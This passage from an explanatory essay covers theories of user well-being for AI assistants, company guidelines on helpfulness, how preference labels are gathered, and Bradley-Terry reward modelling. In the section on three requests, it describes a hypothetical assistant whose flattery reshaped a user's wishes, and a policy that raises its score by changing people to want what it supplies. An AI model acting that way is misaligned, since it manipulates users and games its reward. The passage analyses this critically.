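The remaining reading starts from a list of goods, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and health. If gₖ(o) is how much of good k an outcome brings and wₖ is that good's importance, then

v(o) = Σ wₖ gₖ(o), summed over the goods k.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum gave the best reason to want such a list, which is that people adapt their wishes to what they can get. A woman who never had the chance to go to school may not want schooling and be content without it, yet she still seems to have missed something.

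Someone could have everything on the list, including loyal friends, wide learning and a distinguished career, yet neither enjoy nor want any of it. Calling this an excellent life for that person sounds wrong. Parfit suggested a compromise in which the goods benefit people only when they also want and enjoy them. The list also needs weights, and there is no agreed way to find them.

### Three requests

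Suppose a student asks for the answer to a physics exercise due tomorrow and has an exam on the same material in a month. A novelist sends a weak draft and asks to be told how good it is. A third user once liked evenings with friends but no longer does, because of months of flattering conversation with an assistant, and tonight wants the assistant's company again.

| Reading of u | Student | Novelist | User with changed wishes |
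|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | Give the answer | Praise the draft | Keep talking, judged by present wishes |
| Informed preferences | Give a hint, if the exam matters more to the student than the evening | Criticise, if she hopes to publish | Depends on whether the wish survives learning how it arose |
| Quality of experience | Whichever causes less misery over the month | Praise, unless painful rejections follow | Keep talking, if the contentment lasts |
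| List of goods | Give a hint, for the sake of knowledge | Criticise, for the sake of achievement | Encourage a call to a friend |

The student's case is mostly a disagreement about facts. If the student wants to pass the exam and wrongly thinks that copying the answer will do no harm, even a defender of actual preferences can recommend the hint, as with the shopper's television. But a student who takes physics only because the course requires it, and who will pass anyway, would still want the answer however long they reflected. In that case, only the list of goods gives a reason to prefer the hint.

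Whether flattery helps the novelist depends largely on what she is asking for. She may want sincere praise, which no honest reader can give this draft, so flattery would only appear to satisfy her. If only the quality of her experience matters, that appearance is enough. If she writes purely for fun and will never show the draft to anyone, flattery won't lead to later disappointment, so it is the better response on the experience reading. Experiments are needed to find out how often people actually prefer flattery.

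The third case is a problem for the formula because the formula assigns each user a utility function uᵢ before the assistant says anything. Suppose an evening with friends is worth 8 and one with the assistant 3 by the user's earlier wishes, but 4 and 9 by the present ones. Maximising expected utility favours the friends under the earlier wishes and the assistant under the present ones. If the present wishes count, a policy can raise its score by changing people until they want what it supplies, much like the dealer in Parfit's example. Counting the earlier wishes instead would mean that nobody can benefit from learning to like something new.

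### From choices to amounts of well-being

Even if a user's preferences rank responses by how good they are for that user, averaging requires knowing how much better one response is than another. Decision theorists infer these differences from choices between gambles. Harsanyi believed that the differences measure welfare, and he based a defence of utilitarianism on them. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s, and John Weymark developed the objection in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen Debate on Utility* (1991). On their view, the utilities in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem represent a person's preferences among gambles but need not measure how well off the person is.

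For example, suppose three responses bring a user 0, 36 and 100 units of well-being. The user is cautious and finds the middle response exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best response and a 40% chance of the worst. The utilities that represent these preferences are therefore 0, 0.6 and 1. One policy always gives the middle response, while another gives the best or the worst with equal probability.

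| | Always the middle response | Best or worst, half each |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, from choices | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average well-being | 36 | 50 |

Nobody has made an arithmetical mistake here. The choices are the same throughout, and the two averages favour different policies.

The usual reply is to ask where the figures 0, 36 and 100 came from. We have a fair idea of what it means for one outcome to be better for someone than another, but a much vaguer idea of what it means to be better by 36 units. John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we can make the vaguer idea precise by how much each difference should count when we weigh up risks. On that proposal, the middle response simply is 60% of the way from the worst response to the best.

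This is a good reply to anyone who has no other way to measure well-being. It won't persuade someone who thinks well-being is the quality of experience, because the total of h(t) is another measure, at least in principle. The reply also assumes that the user's choices between gambles reflect only their own good. If a user would take a risk for the sake of Parfit's stranger, the utilities inferred from their choices will include the stranger's recovery.

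### Preferentism and the good assistant

AI researchers have mostly worked with preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The review doesn't cover papers published after 2024.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach preferentist and divide it into four theses:

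- People's behaviour is roughly the maximisation of preference satisfaction, and a utility or reward function can represent their preferences.
- Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

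One can accept some of these theses and reject others. The thesis about a single person matters most for the meaning of u, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several arguments against it. A preference is only an ordering of two options, and it might be a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgment. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and without knowing the reasons it is hard to predict what they would endorse in a new situation. Sometimes a person's reasons don't settle a choice, which leaves their preferences incomplete. This may happen when the choice is between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom.

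Preferences also change. If they change because the person has learned something, the assistant can aim at what the person would want when informed. But preferences can also drift, adapt to bad circumstances or shift when someone deliberately takes up a new way of life, and then the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms. For a general-purpose assistant, the target is the ideal of a good assistant. They still accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework. The student's request suggests that homework is less narrow than it looks.

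A preferentist has at least two replies. The first is that the ideal of a good assistant is incomplete without some account of benefit. A good assistant presumably helps people, and if two policies both respect the norms of the role, a developer still has to decide which helps more. The second is that people negotiating over norms will be guided by what they want, so the norms will still depend on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly meet the second reply by favouring agreements that people can justify to each other over a simple count of preferences. The first reply seems correct in substance, because role norms cover how an assistant should treat its user but not what is good for that user.

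More recent work tries to describe the values behind preferences directly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people care about and why. Such a model could record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or cares about health so they can be there for their children. A preference ordering does not record these reasons. If a user asks about health, an assistant with a thick model might establish that they mean vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

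Edelman and colleagues also criticise the informed-preference reading, because correcting someone's preferences requires deciding what counts as full information and which conditions distort a choice, and neither decision can be based on the preferences alone. This is a fair objection to anyone who presents corrected preferences as neutral. Thick models require a similar decision about which of a person's motives are values and which are fads or addictions. Edelman and colleagues want to base that distinction on philosophical accounts of moral learning and endorsed change, but they describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

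### Paternalism

Every reading of utility except the satisfaction of actual preferences is open to the charge of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. For example, a student who asks for an answer might get a hint instead because the assistant has a view about what the student would want on reflection, would enjoy more in the long run, or ought to know.

One defence separates what is good for people from what others may do about it. A friend can think you are making a mistake and still leave the decision to you. The distinction is sound, but training can erase it. A developer who rewards a policy only for raising u trains it to act on its estimate of the user's good, whatever the user has decided. To keep the distinction, the developer must either forbid some kinds of overriding or count being overridden as a loss to the user, which a large enough benefit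 can outweigh.

Another defence is that assistants often don't know enough to do better by overriding a request. Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that the student would prefer a hint on reflection. If the assistant is right, the hint is better than the answer by 1. If it is wrong, perhaps because the student has ten minutes left to hand in the work, the hint is worse by 5. The expected gain from the hint is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the assistant should give the answer even though the student would probably choose the hint on reflection. Asking a short question may be better still. This defence gets weaker as assistants get better at predicting what people would prefer, so it isn't sufficient on its own.

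Actual preferences avoid the charge only when they are consistent with each other. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from OpenAI's current guidelines, in which a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. Both wishes are the user's own, and under the guidelines the model should ask once, then place the order if the user confirms. If the user orders cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask.

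### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that to be helpful, Claude should attend to users' immediate desires, their deeper goals, the unstated standards a response should meet, their autonomy, and their wellbeing, including their long-term flourishing. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Whether the student gets the answer or the hint would therefore depend on what they care about, as it does on the informed-preference reading.

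Other passages are closer to a list of goods. Anthropic wants Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. It names honesty, encouraging genuine connection and supporting growth as signs of real care, and regards flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. But Claude should respect decisions that are the user's to make. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks unwise, Claude can voice its concerns and should then try to fix it that way.

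OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. An earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), says that models should be safe and useful and should serve what users and developers need. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the version of October 29, 2026, says that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the foundation as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Another of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

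OpenAI rejects optimising for immediate approval, but it also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. It might point out, for example, that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made. *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (Infobae, 2026) reports a similar example, in which a model comparing job offers may use the user's known priorities, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets the user correct them.

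An OpenAI model should thus consider the user's informed preferences when deciding what to bring up, but follow their actual preferences, after any reflection, when deciding what to do. This relies more on actual preferences than Anthropic's approach, which gives long-term flourishing some weight of its own. Both companies' documents describe intended behavior, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

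For the student and the novelist, the two approaches would often lead to similar conversations, in which the assistant mentions the exam or the draft's weaknesses and the user decides. The approaches differ more for the user whose wishes the assistant has changed. Asking that user to confirm what they want protects them from being overruled, but they would be confirming wishes that the assistant produced. Giving weight to friendship for its own sake avoids this problem, but sometimes means urging friendship on people who no longer want it.

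## What a human preference label records

Most of the evidence about utility, however a developer interprets it, comes from people who choose between responses. What a developer can learn from a choice depends on who makes it, which question they answer, and which parts of the answer the developer records.

### From the screen to the dataset

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected labels for an early assistant. Most of the data came from US workers on MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and at first about 20 people produced some 80% of it. In a chat window, an annotator asked the model for help with any text-based task and saw two responses. They picked the "more helpful and honest" one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four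 comparisons.

As in Askell and colleagues' earlier work, annotators mostly applied their own understanding of "helpful". The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and annotators often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. The researchers discarded every comparison in which the annotator had marked the weakest degree of preference, so the dataset has no record of near-ties. The final helpfulness data contained about 118,000 comparisons. In a separate harmlessness dataset, annotators tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, so choosing a response marked it as worse.

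OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT usually judged responses to other people's requests. Customers had written about four fifths of the prompts in the comparison data, and Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors to infer what each customer wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so one misread prompt could affect 36 labels. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. This change in priorities alone could reverse how a contractor ranked the same two responses.

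Less is public about current practice. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in the RLHF textbook, reports that professional workforces now label the data for the most popular models. A developer agrees on detailed instructions with a vendor, which delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. Some applications also collect labels from ordinary users by showing them two responses or a thumbs-up button, and the resulting labels are used for training or only for evaluation. As of 2026, nobody has released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The proportion of human to AI labels used for the latest models is also unknown.

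### What the annotator knows about the user's good

Between the user's utility and the label there are two steps:

user's utility u(x, y) → annotator's belief about it, b(x, y) → annotator's choice.

Annotators rarely know everything that matters, such as who the user is or whether a response is true. If s is one way things might be, and P(s) is the probability that the annotator gives it, then an annotator who is trying to judge the user's good should arrive at

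b(x, y) = Σ P(s) u(x, y, s), summed over the possibilities s.

Suppose an annotator compares the two answers to the television shopper but can't see what the store has in stock. If the store did have an 8K television, buying it would be worth 1 to the shopper instead of −1. With the same purchase probabilities as before, response A would then be worth 0.8 and response B 0.1. An annotator who thinks there is a 70% chance that the store has one gets

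b(A) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.8) = 0.32

b(B) = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.1) = 0.04

and chooses A, the false answer. This annotator was honest, paid attention and reasoned correctly. The label is wrong because they couldn't check a fact.

Bai and colleagues found a similar failure in a reward model trained on their labels. The model scored two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work. One response admitted ignorance and suggested a web search, while the other gave a confident explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model strongly preferred the second. The annotators' labels may not be the only cause, since researchers had written both responses by hand and the reward model had been trained only on model-generated text.

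Annotators can also be wrong about the person. The closest measurements come from a related task, labelling emotions. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that people assigned to posts with the labels that the posts' own writers gave. Agreement beyond chance ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) tested annotators on prompts tailored to a particular user, whose preferences they might not share. The annotators agreed with each other only 40% of the time, but the sample was so small and the results so scattered that this figure is very weak evidence.

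One remedy is to let users judge responses to their own requests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on personal facts from the participant's profile, and the other did not. When the model had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalised response in 38.7% of comparisons and the other in 41.9%. When it was told to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had picked pairs in which the personal facts made a large difference, so these are not typical conversations. The results still suggest that giving an annotator a description of the user may not be enough to reproduce the user's judgment.

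Users' own labels are noisy too. Ten of the participants judged 75 of their comparisons again three days later and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They repeated 59% of the preferences they had first called slight and 74% of those they had called strong. If we ignore ties and assume all comparisons were equally difficult, people who made their usual choice 80% of the time would agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The lower repeat rate for slight preferences gives some support to Anthropic's decision to drop the weakest ones. But near-ties are evidence that two responses are about equally good, so dropping them makes differences look clearer than they are.

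### Beliefs about what the model can do

For some tasks, the annotator also has to judge what the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. On video, a perfect drive along the cliff looks better. But preferring it trains the car to take that road, and if the trained car steers imperfectly, it may go over the edge. An annotator who expects imperfect steering should therefore prefer the longer road.

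Researchers usually model labels by assuming that annotators add up the rewards visible in a clip or compare each action with perfect behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues assume instead that annotators value an action by how they expect the trained agent to behave afterwards. The ideal belief leads to labels that train the best achievable policy. For a simple case with noiseless labels, they prove that if an annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before it. If γ is 0.9, an error of 1 therefore lowers expected return by at most 10.

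They then simulated an agent crossing a small grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels from a simulated annotator who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels from an annotator who assumed the agent had perfect control. Labels based on accurate beliefs led to the highest return at three of the four noise levels. At the fourth, where the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, labels that assumed perfect control led to a higher return (3.11 against 1.47).

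Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether people's labels depend on such beliefs. They recruited 259 people to compare 15 pairs of driving videos, one faster and one more cautious, all showing legal driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. After quality checks, they analyzed 46 people per group, using only the answers those people were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious video more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we draw one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crashes is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw neither video.

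When asked which skills the car needed to learn, participants who had seen crashes expressed more concern about its safety. The crash video therefore probably changed their beliefs about the car, though it may just have made them more nervous about driving in general.

The model's abilities hardly matter when an annotator judges a poem, because the whole response is on the screen, but they matter more when a response begins a longer task. Suppose an assistant can either propose rewriting a user's whole program or offer a small repair. The rewrite may be the better plan and still be worse for the user if the assistant is likely to abandon it halfway. The annotator should take that risk into account because it is part of expected utility.

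### From belief to choice

Even a well-informed annotator may answer a different question from the one the developer intended. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. For the panicking speaker, the second annotator would probably pick the warm answer and the third the blunt one, though they might agree completely about what each answer would do for the speaker.

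Annotators can also be required to choose when they have no preference. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines an annotator's preference as 1, −1 or 0, where 0 stands for indifference, but an even-numbered scale has no midpoint. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, a public dataset. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases where the exchange was exactly the same, the researchers judged that the annotator had no real preference.

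Since the researchers selected those 44 cases for their inconsistency, the 25 don't show that most labels record no preference. Ratings out of 100 may also be less stable than choices between two responses. And an annotator who wavers may have a weak preference that shows up over many choices, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. Random answers about a greeting matter little for expected utility, because no version of the greeting is much better for the user than another. Answers that vary with wording or screen position are worse, because a reward model can learn the pattern.

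Developers normally respond by improving their statistical model of how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to get people to choose the way the model assumes. They considered two rules an annotator might follow. The outcome rule compares the total reward in each clip, and the decision rule compares how far each clip departs from the best possible play. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing one under the outcome rule, but under the decision rule, buying the ticket was a mistake whether or not it won.

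Participants learned a delivery game in which they lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared pairs of routes. The researchers tried to get participants to follow one rule or the other, and measured how well that rule predicted their labels compared with a control group's.

| Intervention | People per group | Closer to the outcome rule? | Closer to the decision rule? |
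|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant score for each route | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game, collect labels in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random jumps, neither new wording significantly moved people towards the intended rule, and one significantly moved them towards an unintended rule. The interventions usually made it easier to learn a good reward function from the labels, but teaching people the outcome rule in the same game produced labels that were worse for learning than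 the control group's.

The groups were very small except in the first experiment, though each person in the training experiments labelled 50 pairs. A more basic limit is that the researchers taught everyone the true value of every coin and move, which made the first step of the chain, from utility to belief, nearly perfect by design. Annotators of an assistant's responses have no such list. Training them to follow a rule may make their choices easier to interpret, but they still won't know facts such as whether the store stocks 8K televisions.

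### Extension, evidence or authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, each of which gives a developer a different reason to act on their judgments. In the first, extension, annotators answer as the designers would if they had time, so the designers can overrule them freely. In the second, evidence, annotators provide information about something independent of the designers' opinion, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. In the third, authority, the annotators' decision counts because of who they are, for example a representative sample of the public, much as a jury's verdict binds people who disagree with it.

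Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, answered contractors' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by their agreement with the researchers. Coyne classifies Bai and colleagues' work as evidence because they let annotators decide what "helpful" meant and didn't filter them by agreement. Neither project fits its category perfectly. For example, InstructGPT's contractors also had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but weren't told whether to go by company policy, their own view or the community's.

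If helpfulness is expected user utility, preference labels can only be evidence of how helpful a response is. Whether response A benefits the television shopper doesn't depend on what the store's designers would have said. If A leads the shopper to buy a useless television, it doesn't benefit them, even if everyone in a representative sample of the public votes for A.

Coyne sees some reason to prefer extension for matters of style and helpfulness, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. That interest may entitle the company to choose a cheerful tone, but it doesn't make the tone good for users. Coyne also allows that designers may themselves aim to track an independent standard, and that they should then choose annotators for their ability to track it. A company that wants its assistant to benefit users has such an aim, so in its case extension amounts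 to evidence.

Users seem to have more authority if utility is the satisfaction of their actual preferences, because nobody else seems entitled to correct them about which goldfish poem they prefer. A contractor who reads the same two poems doesn't share that authority. Authority may have a place in deciding which reading of utility to adopt, or how to weigh one user's good against another's, but a choice between two responses to one prompt is a poor way to ask either question.

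### Choosing annotators, checking them and handling disagreement

On the evidence view, developers should choose annotators for what they know. A physicist can tell whether the solution to the student's exercise is correct, but the student knows better whether the explanation makes sense to them. OpenAI's screening tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. This is reasonable if the researchers judge what customers need better than the applicants do, but otherwise it removes independent evidence.

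Users know their own purposes best, so there is reason to collect labels from them. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since they may favour one that agrees with them. A developer could have users judge whether a response suits their purpose and specialists judge whether it is accurate. Coyne recommends separating judgments in roughly this way, but admits that someone must still decide how much each judgment counts.

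Agreement rates are a weak check on preference labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators only about 63% of the time, and InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The 63% is a poor result if annotators are supposed to extend the designers' judgment, but if their labels are evidence about what is helpful, either side could be right, and the agreement rate doesn't show which. Asking an annotator the same question twice reveals careless or arbitrary answers, but not a consistent habit of taking "helpful" to mean "informative". Developers have to ask annotators how they understood the question to find that habit, and they need some comparisons with verified answers to find factual errors.

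How to treat disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. When they disagree about a fact and err independently, a majority vote helps if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of three annotators is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if a plausible falsehood misleads most people, so that each annotator is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time, and one annotator who can check the claim is more useful than many who can't. When annotators disagree because they imagine different users, the split may reflect a real difference among the people who send that prompt, and a majority vote would erase it. If annotators understood the question they were asked differently, the developer should rewrite it.

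Discarding unreliable annotators is not a neutral fix either. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as a sign that inconsistency is more than random noise. The gap in ratings might partly be an effect of the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 will be both severe and consistent. It is unknown whether the filtered ratings are more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

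## From labels to a score for each response to one prompt

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the false answer A to the truthful answer B in the television example. The developer has to turn these choices into a score for each response, and then turn the scores into a policy, using standard mathematics for both steps.

### Utility plus noise

An annotator forms a belief b(x, y) about how good each response is for the user. The ChatGPT users who judged the same comparisons twice repeated their choice only 68% of the time, so this belief alone doesn't determine the choice. Random utility models account for this by adding noise. The annotator picks the response with the larger b(x, y) + ε, where ε is a new random amount for each response.

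The usual assumption is that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance that ε falls below t is exp(−exp(−βt)). Here β is the choice sharpness. The larger it is, the smaller the noise. Let Δ be b(x, y) − b(x, y′). The annotator picks y if the noise on y′ is less than Δ plus the noise on y. If we average the chance of this over all values of the noise on y, and write z for exp(−βε), we get

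P(y chosen over y′) = ∫ exp(−z(1 + exp(−βΔ))) dz = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), with z running from 0 to infinity.

The result is σ(βΔ), the logistic function of βΔ. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Economists call it the binary logit model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

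One annotator in the previous section thought the store probably had an 8K television, and so valued A at 0.32 and B at 0.04. If all annotators share that belief, Δ is 0.28, and 70% of them choose A when the choice sharpness β is about 3, compared with 57% when β is 1. If they knew what was in stock, Δ would be −0.7, and only 11% would choose A with β at 3.

### Fitting the scores

The developer sees only the labels, not b or β. So the reward model's score r(x, y) stands for the product βb(x, y), and the developer looks for the scores that make the labels most probable. This means minimising the loss

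L(r) = −average of ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where y₁ is the chosen response in each pair and y₂ the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual reward model as a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

In the television example, let g be r(A) − r(B). The loss is then

L(g) = −0.7 ln σ(g) − 0.3 ln σ(−g).

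The loss is 0.693 when g is 0 and 0.727 when g is 2. Its minimum is 0.611, where σ(g) = 0.7 and g = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The reward model therefore scores A above B by about 0.85, although B is better for the shopper by 0.7. The fit reproduces the annotators' choices exactly, so the mistake comes entirely from the labels.

This calculation assumes that many people compared A with B, but usually only one person has. In Bai and colleagues' chat interface, for example, the conversation continued after the annotator's choice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats such a label as one random draw from a population in which some share of people prefers each response, and a single draw is weak evidence of that share. If the only label is for A, the loss is −ln σ(g), which keeps falling as g grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

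A reward model can still reach a gap near 0.85, because it uses the same parameters to score every pair. If confident false answers beat truthful refusals in 70% of similar pairs, a model that doesn't distinguish between those pairs fits the labels best with a gap of about 0.85 for all of them. The 70% is then an extrapolation from other prompts, and its accuracy depends on how well the model groups similar pairs. A model that fits each label too closely loses even this estimate. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how the fitted probabilities can then approach 1 while the gaps between scores grow too large.

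### What the labels can determine

Scores of 0.85 for A and 0 for B fit the labels as well as scores of −99.15 and −100. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, because both imply the same choices. The labels thus determine the differences between responses to one prompt, but not the zero point. Both answers to the shopper have negative utility, but we can't learn this from the labels. We also can't compare scores for different prompts without further assumptions.

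The score is measured in units of the annotators' noise. Because it estimates βb, a belief gap of 0.28 with a sharpness of 3 produces the same score difference as a gap of 0.84 with a sharpness of 1. If β is the same for every pair, the relative distances between responses to the same prompt don't depend on it, but they do depend on the assumed shape of the noise. With Gumbel noise, a response that wins 99% of its comparisons with another is 5.4 times as far ahead as one that wins 70%. With normally distributed noise, the ratio is 4.4. Both ratios come from the same choices, and there is little reason to think that either distribution is exactly right.

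A more serious problem is that the model infers the distances between scores from how often annotators disagree. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. One response wrongly approves a dangerous combination, another gives the right warning in an untidy layout, and a third gives the same warning neatly. If 95% of annotators prefer the untidy warning to the dangerous answer, and 95% prefer the neat warning to the untidy one, both gaps in score are 2.9, even though nearly all the benefit to the user comes from the first improvement. The gap measures how reliably annotators can tell two responses apart, which matches the size of the benefit only if their errors become rarer as the stakes rise.

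*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the strength of preferences from other signals, such as how quickly annotators answer. Faster answers often go with stronger preferences, but some people are slower than others, so the method compares response times only within groups, such as one annotator's labels. On simulated data, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with 61–83% as many comparisons. But response time may not help with the medicines, because an annotator can spot an untidy layout at a glance.

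### When no score fits

With two responses, some gap always fits unless the annotators are unanimous. With three or more, there may be no Bradley-Terry score at all. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition. There must be a positive number h(x, y) for each response such that, for every pair in the data,

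(frequency with which y beats y′) / (frequency with which y′ beats y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′).

The score is then ln h(x, y).

Suppose a third response, C, tells the shopper to check the product pages. If 70% of people choose A over B and 60% choose B over C, the odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 2. The condition requires the odds of A over C to be the product of these, 7 to 2, so about 78% should choose A over C. If only 65% do, no set of scores for the three responses can reproduce all three percentages, even though the majority choices still give a consistent ranking of A, then B, then C.

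Pukdee and colleagues show that a score exists if the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt are statistically independent, as when a developer draws the chosen response from a "good" source and the rejected one from a "bad" source. They warn that independence may fail when the chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one.

When no exact score exists, the fit returns the closest available one, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another), averaged over pairs in proportion to how often annotators compared them. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data, with and without an exact score. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were near the predicted target in both cases. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when an exact score existed and 6.6 when none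 did, and more data would not fully remove the latter error.

The weighting by frequency matters most when preferences form a cycle. The developer's choice of which pairs to compare can then determine which response scores highest. Suppose 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. If they never compare C with A, the model fits the remaining labels perfectly by giving A the highest score, and it predicts that 84% would choose A over C, when only 30% would. If they instead never compare A with B, B gets the highest score.

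Cycles can arise even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. In a simulation in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), about 6% of random mixtures of the six possible rankings produced such a cycle. The simulation doesn't measure how often real preferences over responses are cyclic. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, whose apparently cyclic choices can come from a mixture of several consistent rankings. A single person may also choose cyclically by judging one pair on warmth and the next on detail.

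One can avoid the problem by estimating the probability of each choice directly, without scores. But *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) explains that this gives up a statistical advantage. With K responses and n labels for each pair, a response's score uses the labels from all K − 1 pairs that include it, while a separate estimate for each pair uses only that pair's n labels. The separate estimates can therefore contain larger errors, which training may exploit.

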